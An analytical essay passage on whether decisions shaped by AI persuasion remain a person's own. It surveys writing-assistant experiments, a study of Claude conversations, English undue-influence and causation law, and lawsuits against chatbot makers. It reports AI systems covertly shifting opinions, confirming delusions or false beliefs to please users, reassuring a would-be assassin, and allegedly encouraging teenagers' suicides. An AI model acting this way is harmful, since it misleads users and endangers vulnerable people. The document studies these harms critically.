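Most people did not notice the slant. Of those whose view the assistant's suggestions supported, 10 per cent said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view they opposed. This is clearer evidence of a mistake than the 80 per cent in the trolley experiment, because independent raters judged that 86 per cent of the full sentences suggested by the assistant supported the intended side. Only about a fifth of the people whose view was opposed, and a third of those whose view was supported, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

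Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants at the end what they had thought *before* the task. The assistant had slightly shifted these answers too, by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation. Some people seem to have remembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's than it had been, and someone who thinks she always held a view has no reason to ask what changed her mind.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how people can miss this influence. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions with a similar assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, and then developed the assistant's ideas. Topics that the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the essays, even after the researchers allowed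 for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could edit anything. They did control each sentence, but the assistant had influenced which ideas they considered.

A larger follow-up suggests that an AI's suggestions can shift people's opinions even when people don't accept them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants in the first wrote about standardised testing in schools, and an assistant that favoured testing moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its words. Another group read a list of the same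 arguments before writing, and their opinions shifted less.

The arguments alone therefore don't explain the whole effect. People may treat a slanted essay they have just written as evidence of their own opinion. If so, looking back and endorsing the essay would only repeat the mistake. But writing may also have made people think harder about the arguments than reading a list did, and that extra thought could explain the larger shift. Dolan reports that the experiments were not designed to separate such explanations.

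### Whether a warning helps

In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the AI assistant's bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether the researchers warned them before they wrote or told them immediately afterwards. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier, so they did not have to rely on participants' memories.

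Warnings have worked better elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first two, people who knew the AI could be wrong followed its bad recommendations less often and were less likely to pick up its bias. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, but they repeated its errors less when they later worked alone. These tasks had right answers, so people who doubted the AI could check the item again, which is not possible for someone who doubts a suggested sentence about the death penalty.

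People who are persuaded less after a warning aren't necessarily judging better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT, instructed not to fabricate evidence, tried to talk people out of what economists generally agree are misconceptions about economics. It persuaded people less when they were warned that it was politically biased. If the economists were right, the warning made people less likely to correct an error.

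### What users of Claude approved of and regretted

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and the AI's instructions in advance. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations rather than reading them directly.

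They count an exchange as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. Relying on an AI does not count by itself. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, which distorts her beliefs. It might press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't hold that view, which distorts her value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position, which distorts her action.

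A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. Severe cases involving beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgments, in which a user systematically hands moral questions to Claude, were rarer, as were those involving actions. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 per cent of those about software development.

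They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and for actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). They found no distorted value judgments, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and wrote about it in the same conversation. A user who had wholly adopted Claude's values without noticing would have looked the same as one whose values had not changed.

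In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, and most of those users expressed no regret. Ratings were lower than average when there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions. Some people who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Part of this contrast comes from the method, since the researchers used regret as one sign of distorted value judgments and actions.

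The exact rates are uncertain. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Most of the conversations also differed from the analyst's. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with users who wanted confirmation, and it did not have to overcome their objections. Still, if people are pleased with a conversation that left them believing something false, their approval is poor evidence that their beliefs are sound.

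### How long the change lasts

A belief that survives for months may seem more likely to be a person's own than one she gives up the next morning. Some effects of talking to an AI do last. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

The effect lasted better in a 2024 study by Costello and others, which reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds of messages. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. A fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims as true. The AI answered each person's own evidence, which may have helped the change last. No comparable follow-up exists for the writing assistants; Dolan notes that the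 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects.

Another way to study persistence is to have people talk to an AI repeatedly. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults had four conversations, each a week apart, about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person talked to one of four models and kept the same model throughout. During the first three rounds of each conversation, the software offered ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which makes the exchanges somewhat like the analyst's.

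After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their views. Most who began with strong convictions kept them through all four weeks. Ratings of opinion change varied more, and many were above the midpoint of the scale. People who trusted language models more tended to report more change.

In the writing experiments, people changed without noticing, whereas many in Talk2AI reported that they had changed while still rating their original arguments as strong. They may have overestimated the AI's influence, or they may have added something to their views without giving up their old arguments. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it measured opinions only through participants' own ratings. It also had no comparison group without AI and no follow-up after the fourth week. This evidence is too weak to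 support the claim in the study's title that models can persuade *only* susceptible people.

Even a good measure of persistence would not show whose judgment it was. In Strandberg's experiments, people acquired opinions through a trick and still held them a week later. Someone can also accept an argument after careful thought, forget the details, and drift back to her old view. The convinced analyst may be less sure of A after six months unless she keeps her spreadsheet, even though her judgment was her own when she made it.

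### Disclosing the influence and asking again

A better test would be to tell people what influenced them and see whether they change their minds, but the result depends on what they learn. Suppose the analysts learn that the model would have defended B just as vigorously if it had recommended B first. The convinced analyst has little reason to reconsider, because her own checks don't depend on the model's sincerity. The deferring analyst has lost much of her reason for choosing A. The misled analyst may not change her mind either, because her case rests on the figure of 60 per cent for returning customers, and she would have to learn that the true figure is 35 per cent.

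An experiment needs to tell some people facts about the source and correct the evidence for others. Researchers could randomly assign a model to argue for brand A or brand B, and include a group that hears no argument. A week later, they would tell some participants that chance had decided which brand the model supported. If this closed the gap in preferences between those who heard the case for A and those who heard the case for B, they had probably been relying on the model's recommendation. If the gap remained, they might have accepted the arguments on their merits or been unable to undo the influence.

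To distinguish these, the researchers would tell other participants that an important figure in the argument was false. People who had accepted the argument because of its evidence should become less confident, and the drop should be larger the more the figure had mattered to them. If their opinions hardly changed, they were no longer relying on the evidence they had cited. They might have found other good reasons during the week, so the researchers would also have to ask for their current reasons and check whether those were sound.

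Telling people that a source was biased may not be enough to undo its influence. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers revealed that the scores were invented, people who had received high ones still rated their ability more highly than those who had received low ones. This difference largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how beliefs can outlast their evidence.

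The debriefing by Williams-Ceci and colleagues comes closest to the first disclosure. The shift remained afterward, but because the researchers did not also correct specific arguments, participants may have been unable to undo the influence or may have found the arguments good. The later study in which AI convinced people of conspiracy theories is closer to the second disclosure, because a corrective conversation reversed the change. However, the correction was also persuasion by an AI, so it shows that the new beliefs could change again, but it doesn't show that people were now judging for themselves.

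Such experiments would give results for groups, but the analyst's supervisor wants to know about one person. He can't find out what she would have decided that evening without the model. But he can close the chat and ask what she would recommend if only 35 per cent of A's customers came back, then change another fact and ask again. If her recommendation responds sensibly to the changes, she can now reason with the case for A, even if she is wrong about what first persuaded her.

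## How the law decides whether a decision was a person's own

A supervisor can question the analyst about her recommendation, but a court deciding whether a will expresses its maker's wishes can't question the maker, who is dead. English judges have settled such disputes for centuries and have developed tests for whether a persuaded person still made her own decision. These tests determine whether a will, a contract or a patient's refusal of treatment stands. They don't govern investment memos, but they can be applied to the four analysts by analogy.

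### Led but not driven

In *Hall v Hall* (1868), Sir James Wilde told a jury that people may try to persuade someone who is making a will by arguing with her, appealing to her affection, reminding her of past kindness or pleading future poverty. They may not apply pressure that would "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment". He said this pressure could include persistent begging that she lacks the courage to resist, or demands that she gives in to "for the sake of peace and quiet", even without force or threats.

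Lawyers call the forbidden kind of pressure undue influence, which Sir James Hannen summed up as coercion in *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885). He thought that a will stands even if it was obtained with arguments a jury would condemn, provided they made its maker truly intend the gift. A coerced person, if he could speak freely, would say "this is not my wish, but I must do it". One of Hannen's examples, close to the case of the worn-down analyst, is a man so weak in his last days that merely talking to him tires his brain, until he will do anything for quiet. Hannen added that somebody must have used their power to overbear the will's maker, not merely had it, and that its use must have produced the will.

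Burns (2005), in *Elders and Testamentary Undue Influence in Australia*, calls "coercion" an inexact word for undue influence, since the test requires no force. She also thinks the word does not cover subtle behaviour that goes beyond persuasion but is not strictly coercive. She cites a broader 1856 version of the test, in which the judge asked whether the document really expressed the person's mind. That version is closer to the question of whether a decision was the person's own, because it concerns what the person meant more than what anyone did to them.

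Under Wilde's test, the convinced analyst was led but not driven. The same is true of the deferring analyst, because she trusted the model and did not feel pressed by it. The misled analyst's judgment was also convinced, partly by a false figure. The law of wills treats lies separately, as fraud.

The worn-down analyst gave in for something like peace and quiet. But she was healthy and could have closed her laptop, so a court would expect far more pressure than for Hannen's dying man. She also half believed in brand A by the time she wrote the memo, so her judgment may count as convinced under Wilde's formula.

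### The carer and the house

Even a clear test is hard to apply when the influence took place in private. In *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), the Court of Appeal considered the will of Anna Rea, who had lived with her daughter Rita since a heart attack in 2009. Anna's 1986 will divided everything equally between Rita and her three brothers. In December 2015, when Anna was 85 and used a wheelchair, she made a new will leaving her house to Rita. She said her sons had abandoned her. She died the next year, and her sons challenged the new will.

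The trial judge found undue influence, relying partly on Anna's frailty, her dependence on Rita, and Rita's forceful personality. Rita had also arranged the appointment with the solicitor, and he did not believe her account of how the new will came about. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision because all of this was at least as consistent with persuasion as with undue influence. Rita might have been untruthful, for example, because she did not want to admit that she had encouraged her mother to change the will.

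An older authority had required facts that only undue influence could explain. According to Burns, this made it "virtually impossible" to infer undue influence when the will could be explained another way. The Court of Appeal accepted a less strict rule, that undue influence must be more probable than any other explanation. If another explanation is just as likely, the challenge fails. Judges may also start by assuming that coercion is improbable, since relatives are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or argument.

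The best evidence that Anna had decided for herself was what she did when Rita was absent. She repeatedly told her doctor that she wanted Rita to have the house, and she changed other parts of the draft at a meeting Rita did not attend. She had also rejected several of Rita's suggestions in front of the solicitor, though the trial judge pointed out that none of them affected the house. Someone can decide independently about small gifts and still be under pressure about the large one. Similarly, an analyst who corrects three details in a model's memo has not shown that she was free to reject its conclusion.

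A chat with a model leaves much better evidence of influence than a conversation between a mother and daughter, because the log records every word. But the log is the same whether the arguments convinced the analyst or wore her down. If the worn-down analyst had to prove that the model overbore her, she would fail under the Court of Appeal's rule, since it is at least as likely that the arguments convinced her. The law would then treat the decision as hers because nobody had proved otherwise, without finding that it was hers.

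The case also shows how little a false belief matters under this test. Anna may not have known that Rita still owned a flat, and she told her doctor that Rita had nothing. The judges thought this misunderstanding would, if anything, have made her more willing to give Rita the house. By the same reasoning, the false figure of 60 per cent helps explain why the misled analyst sincerely preferred A. A will can be invalid for fraudulent calumny if someone used false claims to turn its maker against a possible heir. But that person must have known the claims were false or not cared whether they were true. The trial judge rejected this charge because Rita honestly believed that her brothers had abandoned their mother. It is unclear how this requirement would apply to a model, which may not have beliefs or be able to care whether a claim is true.

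### A proposal to change the burden of proof

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, thinks undue influence over wills is too hard to prove. Its *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) proposes that a court should be able to infer undue influence if the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. The court would have to consider any relationship of influence, the suspected person's conduct in relation to the will, and the circumstances in which the will was made. If the court drew the inference, whoever was defending the will would have to show that it reflected the dead person's own freely formed intentions.

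This might have changed the result in Anna Rea's case. Rita was her mother's carer and had arranged the meeting, and the judge who heard her evidence did not trust it. But the solicitor and the doctor were reliable witnesses, and their evidence might have been enough to uphold the will.

The old rule still applies for now. The government missed its May 2026 deadline for a full response to the Law Commission, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026). In November 2026, the minister responsible told a House of Lords committee that her department would respond "as soon as possible" (Rose, 2026, *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills*). She spoke mostly about electronic wills, and Rose reports no commitment on undue influence.

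### When trust is enough to raise suspicion

The law already shifts the burden in this way for gifts and contracts made during a person's life. In *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872), a judge explained why wills are treated differently. Someone who receives a gift or signs a contract took part in the transaction and can be expected to explain it, while someone who inherits may have known nothing about the will. People also often leave a house to a relative or carer, but they seldom give one away while they still need somewhere to live.

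The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out the modern rules in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). The case combined eight appeals involving wives who had put up their homes as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' businesses. Lord Nicholls said that a court must look at how the intention to enter a transaction was produced. Even if a wife fully intended to sign, the transaction fails if her consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will".

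A wife who relies on her husband to manage her money may agree to whatever he suggests, and he may take advantage of this without threatening her or even arguing with her. Because such an abuse is difficult to prove directly, a court will normally infer it if she placed trust and confidence in him over her financial affairs and the transaction calls for an explanation. A gift of nearly everything she owns calls for one, while a birthday present does not. Once the court can draw this inference, the husband has to produce evidence that he did not abuse her trust.

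The law presumes that one person has influence over the other in some relationships, including those of solicitor and client or doctor and patient. It does not presume this of husbands and wives, because it is not strange for a wife to give her husband substantial financial help. Even a solicitor's influence raises suspicion only when a transaction needs explaining. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, the law would presume undue influence whenever a client agreed to pay a solicitor's ordinary fees.

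The deferring analyst resembles the trusting wife because she relies on the model's judgment about money. But her recommendation doesn't call for an explanation, because choosing the brand with better profit margins is ordinary for an analyst. It would call for one if the model had convinced her to put most of the firm's money into the company that made the model. The test therefore uses a strange result as evidence of a bad process. This is sensible for a court that didn't see the decision being made, but the test cannot detect a bad process that leads to an ordinary result.

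Independent advice can help show that a person acted freely, but the House of Lords refused to treat it as proof. Lord Nicholls observed that someone may fully understand a large gift and still be acting under another person's influence. If he is right, understanding a decision is not enough to make it one's own. Lord Bingham thought proper procedures should almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but could only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. The same is probably true of the analysts. A colleague who checked the company's records would expose the false figure at once, but explaining A's accounts to the worn-down analyst would do little for her, because she already understands them.

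These cases are also relevant to the analyst's firm, because the bank had usually done nothing to influence the wife but wanted to rely on a consent that somebody else might have obtained improperly. A bank in that position must take steps to make sure that she gets independent advice, but it doesn't have to investigate the marriage. The Supreme Court extended this duty in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), about a couple who had borrowed jointly, partly to pay one partner's own debts. According to Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, the duty now arises whenever more than a trivial part of a joint, non-commercial loan is for one borrower's sole benefit. A firm that relies on its analysts' approval could similarly bring in a colleague from outside the chat whenever a model has been arguing with an analyst.

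### A patient who refused blood

Medical cases deal more directly with whether a decision was the person's own. In *Re T* (1992), a young pregnant woman was in hospital after a road accident. After spending time alone with her mother, a committed Jehovah's Witness, she told staff that she did not want a blood transfusion. She was not a Jehovah's Witness herself. Staff assured her that there were alternatives and that a transfusion was seldom necessary. After a caesarean she became critically ill, and the Court of Appeal held that the doctors could lawfully give her blood.

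Lord Donaldson accepted that a competent adult may refuse treatment for any reason or none, but he held that doctors must consider whether the patient really means the refusal. She may be refusing only for a quiet life or to satisfy someone else, or persuasion may have left her unable to think and decide for herself. He did not object to strong persuasion as long as the final decision was the patient's own. Her condition and her relationship with the persuader mattered especially. A person who is tired, in pain or depressed finds it harder to resist persuasion, and an argument from a parent or spouse can have more force than the same argument from a stranger.

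This test is more favourable to the worn-down analyst than the wills cases are. She was tired, and she stopped objecting and agreed for the sake of a quiet life, but she had no need to please the model as she might have needed to please her mother. If she had come to believe in A by the next morning, the answer to the doctor's question would have changed since the evening.

The judges also allowed the transfusion because the patient's refusal did not cover the emergency that followed. She had refused blood after hearing that she was unlikely to need it. The same reasoning suits the misled analyst. Her judgment was her own, but it was about a brand to which 60 per cent of customers returned. Once the firm learns that the true figure is 35, it should stop citing her memo as her opinion of A. This conclusion does not depend on finding that she was manipulated.

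Lord Donaldson also said that doctors who remain in doubt about a refusal should resolve the doubt in favour of preserving life. A will, by contrast, stands if its challengers cannot resolve the doubt. The difference seems to exist because wrongly accepting a refusal could kill the patient. Whether the law treats a decision as someone's own therefore depends partly on the consequences of a wrong verdict, which a philosopher asking about ownership would not usually consider.

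### Officials who must listen and then decide

Judges and officials have a duty to expose themselves to persuasion. Suttle and Lillis explain in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) that a fair hearing requires a decision-maker whom either side could persuade. Someone who made up her mind before hearing one of the parties has not given that party a hearing, and a judge who never changes her mind is a bad judge. But the decision must also be an exercise of her own judgment, so a judge who always agrees with the most skilful advocate is a bad judge too.

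Suttle and Lillis use this idea to test models that act as judges. They took 15 cases on which senior judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed, and had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side. If a model's verdict changes with the quality of the advocates while the law and facts stay the same, the advocacy has more influence on the outcome. The same comparison would be useful for human reviewers. If an analyst recommends A after reading a powerful model's case, but would have stayed with B after reading the same figures from a clumsier model, the quality of the writing has partly determined the recommendation.

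An English court can set aside an official's decision if he let somebody else make it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court held that the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, although the law assigned it to the housing minister. The housing minister could have consulted his colleague and even agreed with him every time, provided he considered each case himself.

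The deferring analyst would fail this test if the law had given the decision to her personally. Her rule, to recommend whatever the model still recommended after three objections, was much like the minister's. The convinced analyst would pass easily. The misled analyst would pass too. English courts can set aside an official's decision for an important mistake of fact, but that does not imply that someone else made the decision. A court would have more trouble with the worn-down analyst, who considered the case for hours before giving up, because her written reasons would not show that she gave up.

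### When a score becomes the decision

European data-protection law focuses on the machine's role in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would cover many decisions about loans, but not a choice between clothing brands.

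In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, there would have been a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

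The result of this test depends on whether the score settled the outcome, not on whether the loan officer was convinced by it, trusted it or was too busy to question it. Suppose the four analysts were approving loans, with the model's recommendations in place of the score. The deferring and worn-down analysts would resemble the lender in the SCHUFA case. The convinced analyst would not, because her checks could have changed the outcome. The misled analyst weighed the case herself, so her decision would probably not count as solely automated, even though one invented number tipped it.

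A pattern across many decisions is easier to measure than one person's state of mind. A firm could count how often its reviewers end up disagreeing with the model. But a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret, since reviewers who check everything will also agree with a model that is nearly always right. The firm would learn more by giving reviewers some recommendations it knows are wrong.

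Under European regulators' guidance, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the review is meaningful, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who can only press "approve" does not qualify. The guidance was written for reviewers who had no real chance to object. The analyst had both the authority and the competence, and she objected three times before the model's replies wore her down.

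Later developments have mostly concerned explanation and permission. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data to reach a result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could sometimes rely on such a decision to make a contract even if a human could have decided instead. Britain has replaced its own version of the article. A British Act of 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision came from profiling. None of these changes says what to do about a reviewer whom the system has talked round. (The EU's AI Act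 has separate rules on human oversight.)

### Pressure that nobody exerts

The law of undue influence developed to deal with people such as greedy relatives and dishonest advisers. The House of Lords described its purpose as preventing one person from abusing influence over another, typically by putting his own interests first. The influencer does not always gain money. The mother in *Re T* had none to gain, and a will can fail because of pressure from someone who inherits nothing. But there is always a person whose conduct a court can examine and whose motives help it decide what probably happened.

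Suppose a widower wants to leave his house to his children, but spends three evenings asking a chat model who should inherit it. The model suggests a donkey sanctuary and answers each of his objections at length until he signs a will in the sanctuary's favour to end the discussion. The sanctuary has never heard of him, but if its director had pressed him in the same way, the children would have a case for challenging the will, though a difficult one.

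Wilde told his jury that a will must come from its maker's own volition and must not be "the record of some one else's". The widower's will might not come from his own volition and still not record anyone else's, because the model may have no volition. Wilde's phrase "pressure of whatever character" could be read to include pressure from a machine. Hannen's requirement is harder to meet, because he asked for proof that someone's power over the testator "was exercised". If the company that made the model had instructed it to favour the sanctuary, the children could argue that the company had exercised such power. Without such an instruction, they would have to convince a judge that pressure can be undue even when nobody chose to apply it.

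Other rules protect people even when nobody has done wrong, but they probably wouldn't help the children either. A will is invalid if its maker did not know and approve of its contents, but the widower knew what he was signing. A will is also invalid if its maker lacked mental capacity. The Law Commission wants courts to use the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which depends on whether a person can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information. A man worn out by argument might struggle to weigh it, but a finding of incapacity also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and that kind of tiredness is unlikely to count.

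The Law Commission's new rule on undue influence wouldn't fit the case well either. Whoever defends the will would have to explain how it came about, on the assumption that they usually know. Here the defender would be the sanctuary, which knows nothing about those three evenings. The children's lawyers could ask the model, but its answer would be newly generated text, and the judge would have no more reason to rely on it than the widower had to rely on the rest of what the model wrote.

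## Who is responsible for the decision

Whether a decision was a person's own and who is responsible for it are separate questions. A government minister who signs a long safety order has usually read a summary and trusted her officials for the rest. The order barely reflects her own judgment, but if a bridge collapses because of a mistake on page 90, parliament will question her, not the engineer who wrote that page. Or suppose a man argues, honestly and at length, that his brother should wreck a neighbour's dam. The brother thinks about it for a month, agrees, and wrecks it. The decision was entirely the brother's own, but most people would also blame the man who argued for it.

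The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* separates being responsible from being liable. The responsible person has to answer for what went wrong, and her answer may determine whether the law also makes her pay or punishes her. The analyst can therefore be responsible for a failed recommendation and still have a good answer. To see who else might have to answer, suppose the firm invests in brand A, shoppers dislike its new designs as the store managers feared, and the firm loses most of its money.

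### A free choice and the chain of causation

Every loss has many causes, and courts need some way to stop tracing them back. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the best-known rule in 1959. According to the version quoted in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend to exploit the situation the first created, and the two must not be acting together. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation.

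The House of Lords relied on this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. It held that a man who supplied a drug had not caused the death of the man who took it, because the user was an informed adult who had decided for himself to take it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls it strange to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice, which suggests that the rule requires less freedom than its wording implies.

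Under this rule, whoever supplied the arguments no longer counts as a cause of the outcome once the convinced analyst has decided. Criminal law can still hold persuaders responsible in other ways. If a woman pays a man to kill her enemy and he does, he is the principal and she is his accomplice. Her responsibility depends on his crime, so she is guilty even if the rule traces the death to his free choice. The old English crime of incitement, since replaced by offences of encouraging or assisting crime, also covered encouragement that nobody acted on. These laws would not apply directly to the analyst's case, because choosing the wrong brand isn't a crime and the offences also depend on what the persuader intended or believed.

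Deception changes the result, because the law treats someone who tricks another person into doing harm as having done it himself, much as if he had used a machine. The Court of Appeal has discussed a weak swimmer who goes far out because a supposed friend has falsely promised to rescue him. The swimmer knows he is swimming, but not how dangerous it is. The misled analyst also misjudged a risk because of a false figure, but nobody gave her the figure knowing it was false.

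The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that Hart and Honoré's rule rested on the mistaken assumption that an act can't belong to two people at once. He compared influence to pulling a trigger. If a slight nudge sets someone off, his own character explains most of what he does, and the act is mainly his. If it takes an enormous push to move someone who would otherwise have resisted, the act also belongs to the person who pushed. But a persuader who deliberately exploits a known weakness can't excuse himself by pointing out how little effort it took.

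Feinberg's account suits persuasion better than a rule with only two outcomes, and it doesn't treat blame as a fixed sum. *Causation in the Law* points out that a hired killer contributes just as much to the death as he would if nobody had hired him, so blaming his employer does not reduce his own part. Responsibility can seem finite because damages are a finite sum of money. The entry also suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. If so, a persuader bears more of the risk than someone who leaves a door unlocked.

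### When words overcome another person's will

Hart and Honoré's rule applies only if the second person acts freely, and words can sometimes take that freedom away. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's conviction for involuntary manslaughter in the death of her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, who died by suicide in July 2014. She was 17 and he was 18. They seldom met but were in constant contact by phone and text message. At first she urged him to get treatment for his depression. In his last weeks she pressed him to go through with his plan, reproached him for delaying and made him promise.

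The trial judge found that this pressure was reckless but had not caused the death. Roy had made the plan and begun to carry it out himself, which the judge called "self-causation". He then got out of his truck, just as he had abandoned earlier attempts or sought help. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to get back in although she knew how afraid he was, and then did nothing to save him. In the judge's view, Roy's leaving the truck broke the chain of causes he had started, and Carter's instruction to get back in caused his death.

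The higher court held that this finding included coercion, in the sense of overpowering Roy's will. He was ill and weakened, and Carter was his closest, perhaps only, confidant. The reasoning relies partly on inference, because the trial judge did not expressly find that her words were coercive when he explained his verdict aloud. The calls were not recorded, and the main evidence of what she told him was a text message she sent to a friend two months later.

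Carter's conviction therefore rested on one instruction she gave to someone who depended on her and had already changed his mind. Weeks of argument alone were not enough. A court reasoning this way would be unlikely to find that a model overpowered a healthy analyst who could have gone home. It might decide differently if a lonely, suicidal teenager had relied on a chatbot as his only confidant. The chat log would then preserve the words, which were missing in Carter's case, but no person would have written them.

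### The man at Windsor Castle

An English judge has considered a chatbot's encouragement in a criminal case. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle armed and intending to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes Chail's long conversations that month with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the Replika app. When he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right.

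The order of events counted against blaming the chatbot, because Chail formed his plan early in 2021 and bought his weapon in November, before he joined Replika on 2 December. One psychiatrist thought that loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another thought that its supportive programming may have reinforced what he already intended. Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, but held that his responsibility was "still significant" because he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital, with a reduction for mental disorder but no separate reduction for the chatbot.

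Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered this in the castle grounds, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. If the chatbot's reassurance counts as a cause of the offence, this reply should also count as a cause of the surrender. If both replies came from the same tendency to be affectionate, neither shows that the system supported or opposed the killing.

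### The suits against chatbot makers

Families have since sued the companies instead. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in mid-October 2026 alone. These are allegations, and those in the private suits described below differ considerably.

Some cases concern a chatbot's influence on what a person believed or wanted. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT worsened a Connecticut man's mental illness and convinced him to kill his mother and himself. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

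The lawsuit most relevant to persuasion by argument concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he began by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents say that over three months ChatGPT steered him from Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced the case and two others on 16 October.

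Other suits don't depend on persuasion. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to detect a threat in the accused gunman's messages. A man in North Carolina alleges that it helped his wife plan to kill him, though prosecutors had dropped their case against her for lack of evidence. If his account is true, the chatbot gave her the means to do something she already intended, which Scanlon distinguished from giving a person reasons to act.

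OpenAI denies the Raine family's claims. It replied that, to the extent that anything can be called the cause, Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. This is the kind of causal argument Hart and Honoré described, because it treats the user's act as decisive. The argument is weaker when the user is a child or seriously ill, because the act is then less free and less informed. It also depends on whether the company could have foreseen what happened.

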